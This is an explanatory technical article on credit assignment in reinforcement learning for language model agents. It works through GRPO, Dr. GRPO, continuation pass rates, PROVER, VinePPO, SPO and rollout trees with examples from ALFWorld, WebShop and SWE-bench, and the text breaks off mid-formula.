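# Credit assignment and step-level reward in reinforcement learning for language model agents

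## How a language model agent is trained, and why one final reward says little about each step

A language model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several turns. It issues a command, a search query or a click, reads the result, and then acts again. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm updates the model's parameters to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. In most such training, each attempt gets a single score at the end, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much of that score to attribute to each step.

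The problem is older than language models, but research on it has grown quickly since models began using tools. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026. Of the 56 that propose a credit assignment method in the strict sense, 31 deal wholly or partly with agents.

### One task, turn by turn

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text simulator of household chores in which an agent must find an object, often heat, cool or clean it, and put it somewhere. Suppose the instruction is to put a clean mug on a shelf. The agent starts in a kitchen and reads that it contains a countertop, a microwave, a sink and a shelf. It goes to the countertop and sees a knife and a plate. It goes to the microwave, finds it closed, opens it and sees a mug. It takes the mug, goes to the sink, cleans the mug, goes to the shelf and puts the mug down.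 After these eight actions, the simulator returns a reward of 1.

The state is everything that is true in the kitchen at a given moment. ALFWorld stores it as a list of facts, for example that the agent is at the microwave, the microwave is closed and the mug is inside. After its second move, the agent reads only that the microwave is closed. Researchers call this partial observability, and they call a task with this property a partially observable Markov decision process. Since the agent cannot see the full state, it has to act on its history, meaning the instruction plus the actions and observations so far.

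A language model agent's action is everything the model writes in one turn, usually some reasoning followed by a command. A step (or turn) is one action together with the observation that follows it. A trajectory (or rollout) is one complete attempt, and the score at its end is the outcome reward. ALFWorld agents usually get at most 50 turns, a limit known as the interaction budget. An agent that found and washed the mug but ran out of turns would get 0, the same score as an agent that never left the countertop.

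Online shopping is another common task in this research. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides a mock shopping site with 1.18 million real products, where the agent searches, browses and buys an item to match a written request. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 when it makes the purchase. The reward is the share of the requested attributes, options and price limit that the product meets, multiplied by a factor for being the right type of product. For example, one request asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are waterproof and soft-soled and cost less than 90 dollars. A pair that meets everything except the colour earns 0.75. This gives partial credit for the purchase but doesn't show which search or click went wrong. The WebShop success rate counts only rewards of exactly 1.

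Multi-hop questions, such as those in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, Musique and Bamboogle, need facts from more than one document. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer them by querying a search engine, and rewarded the models only when the final answer exactly matched the reference answer.

### From one reward to a change in the model

The agent's policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the probability that the model gives to each possible action after a given history; $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Training looks for parameters with a high expected outcome reward $J(\theta)$. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move them:

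$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R(\tau)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\right]$$

The term on the right, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$, is the change in the parameters that would make action $a_t$ more probable after history $h_t$. The factor in front of it sets the sign and size of that change. $R(\tau)$ is the outcome reward of the trajectory $\tau$, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward on the same task. The update raises the probability of every action in the trajectory if $R(\tau)$ is above $b$, and lowers it if $R(\tau)$ is below $b$. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the action, and a good baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy.

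The formula does not include the environment's probabilities. The probability that the microwave holds a mug affects how likely a trajectory is, but it does not depend on $\theta$, so it drops out of the gradient. The agent can therefore learn from attempts in the kitchen without a model of how the kitchen behaves.

The problem is that $R(\tau)-b$ does not depend on $t$, so it is the same number for all eight steps. Ideally, each step would instead use the advantage of its action. The value $V(h)$ is the expected outcome reward if the current policy continues from history $h$. The action value $Q(h,a)$ is the expected outcome reward if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows that policy. The advantage, $A(h,a)=Q(h,a)-V(h)$, is how much better $a$ is than what the policy does on average at that point.

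Suppose the agent succeeds in 40% of attempts when it is standing before the closed microwave, and in 60% once it has opened the door. Opening the door then has an advantage of +0.2 in every rollout, including the ones that later fail. Putting the true advantage into the formula would give the same expected gradient, usually with much less noise. Nobody knows the true advantage, but a critic, a second model that learns to predict future reward, can estimate it. The critic uses extra memory, and its estimates have errors.

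### GRPO: a comparison within a group

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made the method famous a year later, sometimes gets the credit. GRPO drops the critic. For each task the current policy produces a group of $G$ trajectories, and each trajectory's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

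$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token (a word or word fragment that the model reads or writes) in trajectory $i$ receives this same number. The method does not depend on a trajectory's internal structure, so trainers can apply it unchanged to a single answer or to fifty turns of tool use. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question. Agent rollouts take longer, and groups are smaller. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes a typical current set-up of 16 tasks per update with eight rollouts each, for 250 updates, or 32,000 rollouts in all.

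GRPO then computes a clipped term $C_{i,j}$ for each token $j$ of trajectory $i$:

$$C_{i,j}=\min\Big(\rho_{i,j}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,j},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)$$

It averages these terms over the $|\tau_i|$ tokens of each trajectory and then over the group, and maximises the expected average minus a penalty:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{mean}_i\Big(\frac{1}{|\tau_i|}\sum_j C_{i,j}\Big)\Big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

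The ratio $\rho_{i,j}$ compares the probability of token $j$ under the model being updated with its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping limits how far updates on old data can move the model. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient of the clipped term once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its probability has fallen by 20%. Clipping matters when trainers take several updates from one batch of rollouts. Shao and colleagues took a single update per batch, so the ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect.

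The last term charges the model for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed copy of the model, at a price $\beta$ that some trainers set to zero. It measures the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

This is the average, over outputs $y$ drawn from the trained policy, of the log of the ratio between the trained policy's probability of $y$ and the reference's. It is zero when the two policies agree. If the reference gives two actions 50% each and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.51, so unlike an ordinary distance, the divergence depends on their order.

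Much of an agent's trajectory is text from the environment, such as search results, error messages and room descriptions. If the objective included this text, the model would be trained to produce it after a success and to avoid it after a failure. Trainers therefore have to mask the environment's tokens, which means leaving them out of the objective's sum, though the model still reads them as context. Masking follows directly from the policy gradient, in which the environment's probabilities do not appear, although it is sometimes presented as a trick for stability.

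Jin and colleagues tested the effect of the mask by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to search, with and without it. They used PPO, the critic-based method from which GRPO descends. The model's average exact-match score over seven question sets was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without. They report one score per condition and no spread across repeated runs, but the masked model scored higher on all seven sets.

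### Eight rollouts, two successes

Say the agent attempts the mug task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{2\times 6}/8$, or 0.433. Each successful rollout gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433=+1.73$ and each failed one $(0-0.25)/0.433=-0.58$, on every token the model wrote. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, with seven in place of eight in the denominator, gives +1.62 and -0.54.)

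Some versions of GRPO leave out the division. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing gives too much weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves, and they proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which omits it. Without the division, the successful rollouts among the same eight get +0.75 and the failed ones get -0.25.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how dividing by the standard deviation changes the group's total update. With rewards of 0 or 1, and ignoring clipping and the KL term, the update is a contrast between the successful and failed rollouts, multiplied by a single number. That number is the standard deviation of the group's rewards in GRPO, and the standard deviation squared if the division is left out.

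| Successes out of 8 | Advantages with division (success / failure) | Advantages without division (success / failure) | Multiplier with division | Multiplier without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 / -0.38 | +0.88 / -0.13 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 / -0.58 | +0.75 / -0.25 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 / -1.00 | +0.50 / -0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 / -2.65 | +0.13 / -0.88 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
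| 8 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap between lopsided and evenly split groups but does not reverse it. A group with seven successes and one failure still has a smaller multiplier than an evenly split group, 0.33 against 0.50. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives the common account that GRPO puts the most weight on prompts that are almost decided. That is true of single rollouts, since the one failure among seven successes gets an advantage of -2.65, but not of the group as a whole.

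In practice the choice seems to matter little. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, tried both options in a step-level extension of GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter model. Success on ALFWorld was 90.8% with the division and 90.2% without it, and success on WebShop was 72.8% with it and 75.2% without it. Both differences are smaller than the spread they report. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found almost no difference with a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, though it used only 80 training steps and two seeds.

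Dr. GRPO also removes the factor $1/|\tau_i|$, which divides by length, and this may be the more interesting change for agents. With that factor, a failed attempt of 40 turns spreads its -0.58 over many more tokens than one of eight turns, so each wasted step in the long attempt is penalized less. Liu and colleagues saw the effect in single answers, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with plain GRPO wrote longer wrong answers than one trained with Dr. GRPO.

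The empty rows of the table are the more serious loss. When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the rewards contribute nothing to the model's update, even if five of the eight attempts got as far as washing the mug. The same happens when all eight succeed. If the agent solves a task with probability $p$, the chance of such a group is $p^8+(1-p)^8$, or 66% when $p$ is 5%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the measured solve rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. DAPO, another variant, discards these groups and samples more until it has enough groups that contain both successes and failures. This avoids wasted updates, but the model still learns nothing from the discarded attempts, and in Bay and Yearick's small simulation DAPO took 3.5 times as much sampling.

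### Equal credit for unequal steps

In one of the mixed group's six failures, the agent opened the microwave, took the mug, washed it and then put it on the wrong piece of furniture. Opening the microwave was a good move, but the update makes it less likely, because it applies the same -0.58 to it as to the mistake. In one of the two successes, the agent looked in a drawer before it did anything useful, and the update makes that detour more likely, at +1.73.

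Over enough rollouts these errors cancel, which is why GRPO works. Suppose the agent opened the microwave in both successes and in three of the failures. The pushes add up to $2\times 1.73-3\times 0.58$, or about +1.73, so the move becomes more likely overall, although three of its five pushes were negative. If the detour to the drawer appeared in one success and three failures, its pushes add up to zero, as they should for a step that makes no difference.

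With two successes, though, chance has a large effect. If the agent makes the detour in half of its attempts, whether or not it succeeds, there is a one-in-four chance that both successes include it, and the drawer may then look as valuable as the microwave. The cancelling also assumes that the same step recurs in comparable situations. Two agents that write free text and move through a kitchen in different orders rarely share a history for long.

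*Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (mid-2026) reports reruns of four methods on ALFWorld with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Plain GRPO, which gives every step in a trajectory equal credit, reached 75.8% success. Three methods that add credit below the level of the whole trajectory reached 85.5%, 87.8% and 90.1%. The paper proposes the highest-scoring method, so the ranking among the three deserves some caution, but all three beat GRPO by at least 9.7 percentage points. Equal credit does teach an agent a good deal, but it seems to teach less than finer-grained credit.

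### Why agents are harder than single answers

A model that solves a mathematics problem also gets one reward for many tokens, but agent tasks are much longer. Zhang estimates that a grade-school mathematics problem takes one turn and 200 to 800 tokens, an ALFWorld or WebShop task takes 5 to 20 turns and up to 30,000 tokens, and a SWE-bench software repair task takes 20 to more than 100 turns and often over 100,000 tokens. In a longer task, more steps share one reward, and the effect of an early choice may appear only dozens of turns later. How much noise this adds depends on the baseline, how the actions relate to one another and which trajectories the policy produces, so no single multiplier per turn applies to every case.

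Hidden state creates a difficulty for agents that does not arise in a longer proof. In the mug task, the agent looked on the countertop first and found nothing. That was a reasonable place to look given what it had read, so penalizing the choice would treat missing information as a bad decision. Two rollouts with identical text so far may also be in different situations, because the mug was elsewhere or a web page had changed. The difference between their rewards is then not a fair measure of the next action.

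An agent also takes many kinds of action, such as planning, picking a tool, wording a query, recovering from an error and formatting an answer, and some affect the outcome much more than others. In a WebShop episode, GRPO gives the same advantage to a click on the wrong product, which the agent can undo in a turn or two, and to a click on the buy button, which ends the episode.

A trainer also can't easily check the steps one by one. A line of algebra is right or wrong when the model writes it, but the value of a search query depends on what the search engine returns, and often on what the agent does with the result. Shao and colleagues described a version of GRPO that rewards each reasoning step, but it needs a model that can score the steps, and such scores are harder to obtain for agents. Some environments do track partial progress. ALFWorld can detect that a potato is hot but not yet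 on the countertop, which is useful but doesn't show whether opening a particular drawer was sensible.

Collecting more rollouts would help the errors cancel, but for many agents this takes too much computing time. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, studied agents that build machine learning models, where one execution of the agent's code took nearly 200 seconds on average. A group of eight rollouts with 20 executions each would therefore need almost nine hours of computing. They generated artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 training samples, which cut execution time to under 15 seconds.

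## Measuring a step by restarting the task before and after it

A trainer can measure a step's contribution by rerunning the task from the states just before and just after it. The share of attempts that succeed from a given state is that state's continuation pass rate. If the rate is higher after the step than before it, the step probably helped.

The comparison also works for a segment of several consecutive steps. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, treat such a segment as one long action. Its advantage is again the action value minus the value of the starting state. For a segment that runs from turn $\ell$ to turn $m$, this is

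$$A_{\text{seg}}=\sum_{j=\ell}^{m}\gamma^{\,j-\ell}\,r_j+\gamma^{\,d}\,V(s_{\text{post}})-V(s_{\text{pre}})=V(s_{\text{post}})-V(s_{\text{pre}})$$

Here $s_{\text{pre}}$ and $s_{\text{post}}$ are the states before and after the segment, $r_j$ is any reward given on turn $j$, and $d$ is the number of turns in the segment. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The second equality holds if the environment gives no reward before the end of the task, $\gamma$ is 1, and the segment does not end the task. With rewards of 0 or 1, $V$ is the probability of success, and the continuation pass rate estimates it.

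The restarts have to begin from exactly the state the original attempt was in, and the same fixed policy has to produce the original attempt and all the continuations. Jung and colleagues also assume that repeating the segment's actions would always lead to the same next state. If a search engine returns different results for the same query, the difference in pass rates also depends on which results the agent happened to get.

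### What eight continuations can show

Suppose the agent in the mug task has looked at the countertop and found no mug. It then spends two turns going to the microwave and opening it. A trainer restarts the agent eight times from the state before these two turns and eight times from the state after them. The agent succeeds three times from the earlier state and six times from the later one, so the estimated advantage of the two-turn segment is $6/8-3/8=0.375$.

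With $K$ continuations from each side, the standard error of this estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{pre}}(1-p_{\text{pre}})+p_{\text{post}}(1-p_{\text{post}})}{K}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.375\times0.625+0.75\times0.25}{8}}\approx 0.23$$

An approximate 95% interval for the effect of opening the microwave runs from -0.08 to 0.83. This includes zero, so sixteen continuations are not quite enough to show that the step helped. Halving the error would take four times as many continuations, or 64.

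| Continuations from each side ($K$) | Continuations in all | Standard error at these pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.23 |
| 32 | 64 | 0.11 |
| 128 | 256 | 0.06 |

Most steps change the pass rate less than finding the mug does. If a segment raises the pass rate from 45% to 55%, about 200 continuations from its start and another 200 from its end are needed before the difference is twice its standard error.

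A continuation takes less computing than a full attempt because it starts partway through. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that it takes about half as much on average, if the starting points are spread evenly. Sixteen continuations then take about as much computing as the original group of eight full attempts. For the machine learning agents described above, whose group of eight would need almost nine hours of computing, measuring one segment with sixteen continuations would take roughly another nine.

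### PROVER: one segment per group

Jung and colleagues reduce this computation by measuring only one segment in a group. Their method, PROVER, has three stages, which they call propose, verify and credit.

In the first stage, a second language model acts as a judge and proposes a segment. PROVER uses only groups of eight rollouts in which one to three succeeded, and takes the shortest successful rollout from each group. The judge, by default GPT-5.4-mini, reads this rollout in full and can search the failed ones. It looks for a mistake that several failed rollouts share, and returns the shortest segment of the successful rollout that avoids or fixes it, up to four turns long.

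To check the proposal, the trainer restores the environment and interaction history from just before and just after the segment, then runs eight continuations from each point with the current policy. The model does not train on these continuations.

The credit stage adds any positive estimate to the GRPO advantage of every token the model wrote in the segment. Jung and colleagues use the form of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so if two of eight rollouts succeed, each successful one has an advantage of +0.75. A segment in one of these rollouts with an estimate of 0.375 would get +1.125, and the rest of that rollout would stay at +0.75. A zero or negative estimate leaves the advantage unchanged. The judge decides only where to measure, whereas in some other methods a judge sets the credit.

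They trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters for 100 updates on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions. Average success rose from 54.1% with GRPO to 59.4% with PROVER for the smaller model, and from 60.1% to 64.4% for the larger one. PROVER also beat GRPO when GRPO received a matching number of extra rollouts. For the larger model, they then varied how the segment was chosen and kept everything else the same:

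| Who chose the segment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions | Average | Positive estimates on search questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (plain GRPO) | 93.8% | 45.7% | 40.9% | 60.1% | – |
| Random choice | 94.0% | 42.4% | 42.8% | 59.7% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.5% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 62.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 94.8% | 46.2% | 43.5% | 61.5% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.3% | 47.9% | 47.0% | 64.4% | 62.5% |
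| GPT-5.4 | 96.3% | 47.2% | 43.8% | 62.4% | 58.5% |

Measuring random segments did no better on average than plain GRPO, so the gain seems to come from measuring the right segments. The judge doesn't have to be large. GPT-5.4 led on none of the three tasks, and a self-hosted 9-billion-parameter model did best on ALFWorld. But the ranking among the judges may be partly chance, because the spreads Jung and colleagues report for their main results come from repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs.

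PROVER generated 2.4% more tokens than GRPO on ALFWorld, 11.6% more on WebShop and 16.8% more on the search questions. The ALFWorld figure is probably low because the model soon solves most of those tasks, which leaves few groups with only one to three successes.

### A bonus for segments that do nothing

PROVER counts negative estimates as zero, which biases the average bonus upward. Suppose a segment has no effect, and the agent succeeds half the time whether it restarts before or after the segment. With eight continuations from each point, chance alone produces a positive estimate 40% of the time and a negative one 40% of the time. The positive estimates average 0.24, and the negative ones would cancel them if they were kept. Because they are set to zero, the segment gets an average bonus of about 0.10, compared with the +0.75 that the whole rollout receives. If the pass rate at both points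 is 25%, the average bonus is 0.08.

Jung and colleagues acknowledge the bias in an appendix. They prove that the plain difference in pass rates is unbiased for a segment once the judge has chosen it, and say that this no longer holds when negative estimates are dropped. Their rule adds any positive estimate in full, without requiring statistical significance or shrinking small estimates toward zero. The only protection against noise is $K$, and $K = 8$ gives fairly weak protection. Raising $K$ to 32 would cut the average bonus for a useless segment to about 0.05, but would require four times as many continuations. A trainer could also use half of the continuations to decide whether a segment qualifies and the other half to set its bonus, positive or negative. Errors would then cancel on average, but each estimate would be noisier.

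At $K=8$, a segment with no effect gets a positive estimate at most 40% of the time, whatever the pass rate. On the search questions, the judges' segments got positive estimates 58.5% to 72.4% of the time, which is more than the bias can explain, so many of them must have helped. Random segments got positive estimates only 19.5% of the time, which chance could explain entirely.

### Measuring many points

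In mathematics, a restart requires only the text so far, and researchers have measured pass rates at many more points. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) ran nine continuations from every reasoning step in a solution and used the change in pass rate from before a step to after it as that step's advantage. This replaced the critic in PPO and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

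The VinePPO experiments used models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters and two sets of mathematics problems. Each VinePPO update took up to five times as long as a PPO update for the smaller model and up to twice as long for the larger one, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two-thirds for the larger. It worked with one or three continuations per step, though nine gave better results. A single continuation gives a very noisy measurement, but the errors cancel over many steps because VinePPO keeps the negative differences.

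To check the estimates, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 continuations from each step of some solutions and treated the result as the true value. VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of it 70% to 90% of the time, while the accuracy of PPO's critic rose only to 65%. For most of training, the critic was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

An accuracy of 70% to 90% is surprisingly high for nine continuations. If the true pass rate is 0.5, the nearest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05. Most of the states must therefore have had pass rates near 0 or 1, where the model was almost certain to fail or almost certain to succeed. This fits another of the paper's findings, that most steps changed the chance of success little or not at all. It is also a good reason to choose carefully where to measure.

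Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO), restarted the task from fewer points. SPO finds tokens to which the model gave a low probability, where the solution could have gone another way, and puts an equal number of them in each segment. With nine continuations at each boundary and a 1.1-billion-parameter model, SPO scored 56.7% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. Cutting after every two uncertain tokens was slightly better than after every five, and cutting after every hundred was much worse.

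SPO also uses a mask to update only the uncertain tokens, which had a large effect. Without the mask, SPO scored 55.0%. GRPO with the mask and no extra continuations scored 53.6%. Adding the mask to GRPO takes little compute, and it achieved most of the improvement without measuring any intermediate state.

Measuring every step usually takes too much computation for agents. With nine continuations per turn, a 20-turn attempt would need about 180 continuations, equivalent to 90 full attempts. Jung and colleagues tried a reduced version of SPO that cut each successful rollout in the eligible groups into thirds and ran eight continuations from each of the two inner boundaries. On ALFWorld, the 4-billion-parameter model generated 78% more tokens than with GRPO. Its average success over the three tasks was 60.6%, against 60.1% with GRPO. The 2-billion-parameter model averaged 50.5%, against 54.1%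 with GRPO. This version is much coarser than the original SPO, so the result is better evidence about fixed boundaries in agent tasks than about SPO in mathematics.

### Rollout trees

A rollout tree keeps its continuations as training data, whereas VinePPO and PROVER discard theirs after counting the successes. Several continuations branch from a shared beginning, and some of them branch again. The value of each branching point is the average outcome of all the continuations below it, and the advantage of a branch is its value minus the average value of its siblings.

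Guo and colleagues built trees with three levels and six branches at each point, which gives 216 complete answers to one question. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model this way and tested it on 500 competition problems. With answers limited to about 2,000 tokens, it solved 73.6% of them, compared with 62.0% for GRPO. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it solved 84.8%, compared with 84.0% for GRPO. Training on trees seems mainly to have helped the model reach its answers in fewer tokens.

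*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to agents, with one agent step at each node. Attempts share their early steps, which saves tokens and tool calls. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* estimates that $M$ full attempts with $N$ branches each take about as much computation as $M(1+N/2)$ ordinary attempts. Two attempts with six branches each would produce 14 outcomes with about the computation of eight ordinary attempts. According to *TreeHCA* (2026), some methods branch at random steps and others favour points where the model was uncertain. *RTPO* (2026) judges the current turn by running several alternatives from the same state and comparing them.

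Saving tokens doesn't always save time. In Jung and colleagues' tests on ALFWorld, a small tree generated 35% fewer tokens than GRPO, but each update took 7.2 minutes, compared with 3.4 for GRPO. They attribute the extra time to restoring the environment and to branches waiting for one another.

*RTMC* (Wang, Zheng and Xu, 2026) avoids restarts by taking eight ordinary rollouts of the same software repair task and looking for points where two of them had made the same progress. A rule-based summary records which parts of which files the agent has read, its edits and its test results, but not the order in which it visited the files. Rollouts with the same summary share a node. An action's advantage is the average outcome of the rollouts that took it at that node, minus the average outcome of all the rollouts there.

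The difficulty is that most nodes contain only one rollout, so there is nothing to compare it with and the advantage is zero. Wang and colleagues therefore blend the value of each node with the success rate $\bar R$ of the whole group, which counts as two extra visits. If a single rollout with outcome $G$ reaches a node, the advantage becomes

$$G-\frac{G+2\bar R}{3}=\frac{2}{3}\,(G-\bar R)$$

This is two-thirds of the advantage that GRPO without the division would give the whole rollout, apart from small step rewards and a slight discount. The method therefore gives most steps in a rollout equal credit, and makes a comparison only where rollouts reach the same state.

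They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model and tested it on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 46.8% before training, 49.0% after GRPO, 50.4% after GRPO with small step rewards and 52.2% with the tree. The tree's lead over GRPO with step rewards is nine problems, and they chose the best checkpoint for each method. Without the blending, the tree scored 49.7%, below GRPO with step rewards. *Back to the Definition* (2026) argues that the estimate is essentially the same as the one in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization*, which also compares rollouts that pass through the same state.

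### Choosing where to train

Pass rates can also help a trainer decide where attempts should begin. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* that a group of eight attempts is most informative when about half succeed. Four successes give 16 ways to pair a success with a failure, while one success gives only seven. A pass rate of one half also minimizes the chance that all the rewards in a group are equal.

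Prefix sampling moves the pass rate of lopsided groups toward one half. If only one or two of eight attempts succeed, the trainer gives the agent a head start by letting it continue from the first part of a successful attempt. If six or seven succeed, the agent continues from the first part of a failed attempt. A controller adjusts the length of the replayed part. For example, when the average pass rate of hard groups rises above 53%, it shortens the head start by 5% of the attempt's length.

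The trainer masks the replayed steps, just as it masks the environment's text. Otherwise, the outcome of the new continuation would reward or punish old actions that the current policy did not choose.

On SWE-bench Verified, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model matched the best score from ordinary training in 66 hours instead of 133, and its best score was 29.5%, compared with 27.4% for ordinary training. A 32-billion-parameter model came within evaluation noise of the best ordinary score in 173 hours instead of 268. The scores are averaged over eight evaluations of each checkpoint, but not over several training runs. In a mathematics experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, training converged after 211 updates without replay, 186 with head starts alone and 110 with both head starts and handicaps, so practising from bad positions helped at least as much as practising from good ones.

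Zhu and colleagues claim that rewards give the strongest signal at a success rate of one half, not that this is the ideal difficulty for learning in general. An agent that trains at this rate can still be practising something of little use.

### What a restart has to restore

Zhang separates three operations that people often call a restart. Feeding the earlier text back into the model restores its context. Resuming the exact decoder state also restores the model's stored intermediate computations and the state of its random sampler. Restoring an environment checkpoint brings back the files, web pages or rooms that the agent was acting on. VinePPO needs only the first operation because a mathematics problem has no external environment to restore, but an agent that has edited files also needs those files restored.

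Some trainers save the environment's state directly. Zhu and colleagues instead replay the saved actions from the beginning, which needs no snapshot support but works only if the same actions lead to the same result. On a live website, for example, a product may have sold out before the replay. Zhang recommends running supposedly identical restarts several times to measure how much the results vary. A difference between two steps means little if it is smaller than this variation.

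A restart also needs to restore the parts of the state that the agent can't see. In the mug task, the simulator's state includes the mug's location in the microwave, which the agent has not yet observed. If a trainer restores the agent's text but lets the simulator place the mug somewhere new, the pass rate before the microwave is opened averages over many mug locations, while the pass rate afterwards is measured with the mug visible in the microwave. The difference between the two rates then combines the value of opening the microwave with the effect of changing the mug's location.

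Restoring the mug to its real place solves that problem, but opening the microwave then gets more credit than opening an equally promising drawer, only because the mug happened to be in the microwave. To find out whether the microwave was a good place to look given what the agent knew, the trainer has to average the estimate over many kitchens that would have looked the same to the agent at that point.

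The state also includes the number of turns left. If every continuation starts with a fresh allowance of 50 turns, the measurement doesn't penalize an agent for wasting 20 turns searching drawers.

### When the text cannot settle the sign

Zhang gives two formal results on what these comparisons can establish. The first applies when a trainer restores the complete state before an action, runs both the agent's action and a reference action from that state, and continues both under the same policy, turn limit and scoring rule. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the causal effect of the agent's action compared with the reference. In PROVER, the reference is whatever the current policy would have done from that point. Comparing the segment with doing nothing would also be valid, but it would measure a different effect and give a different number.

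Comparing rollouts that have already been collected, as RTMC does, requires two further assumptions. The first is that each action had some chance of being taken in the matched state. The second is that the state description includes everything that affected both the choice of action and the outcome. A short summary of which files an agent has read can easily leave out such a factor.

The second result shows how badly things can go when the log is incomplete. Suppose a website shows a pop-up half the time, and the log does not record it. The agent takes action 1 when it sees the pop-up and action 0 when it does not, and it always succeeds. The log then shows the same history every time, a mixture of the two actions and a reward of 1 for both. Two different worlds fit this log equally well:

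| Pop-up | Action taken | Observed reward | Reward for the other action in world A | Reward for the other action in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, action 1 always works and action 0 works only when there is no pop-up, so action 1 is better by 0.5 on average. In world B, action 0 always works and action 1 works only with the pop-up, so action 1 is worse by 0.5 on average. The log is identical in both worlds, so a trainer could not learn whether to reward or penalize action 1, even with more data of the same kind. Restoring the page with its pop-up and trying both actions would show which world is the real one, because action 0 would fail in world A and work in world B.

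### The number depends on who continues

A continuation pass rate also depends on which policy continues the task. Suppose a coding agent finds the function that causes a bug. A weak policy can't write the fix, so its pass rate is 5% both before and after the step. A stronger policy's pass rate rises from 30% to 90%. A policy that almost always finds the function anyway may succeed in 95% of attempts from either point. The step's measured value is therefore 0 with the first policy, 0.6 with the second and 0 with the third.

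PROVER and VinePPO run the restarts with the current policy, which is the right choice for estimating the advantage in the policy gradient. But a sound step then gets no credit until the agent can make use of it, and an estimate from early in training may be wrong later.

Other methods deliberately let a different model continue. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, describe process advantage verifiers, a method from 2024 that scores a step as

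$$r^{(i)}=p_{\theta}^{(i)}+\alpha\left(p_{\mu}^{(i)}-p_{\mu}^{(i-1)}\right)$$

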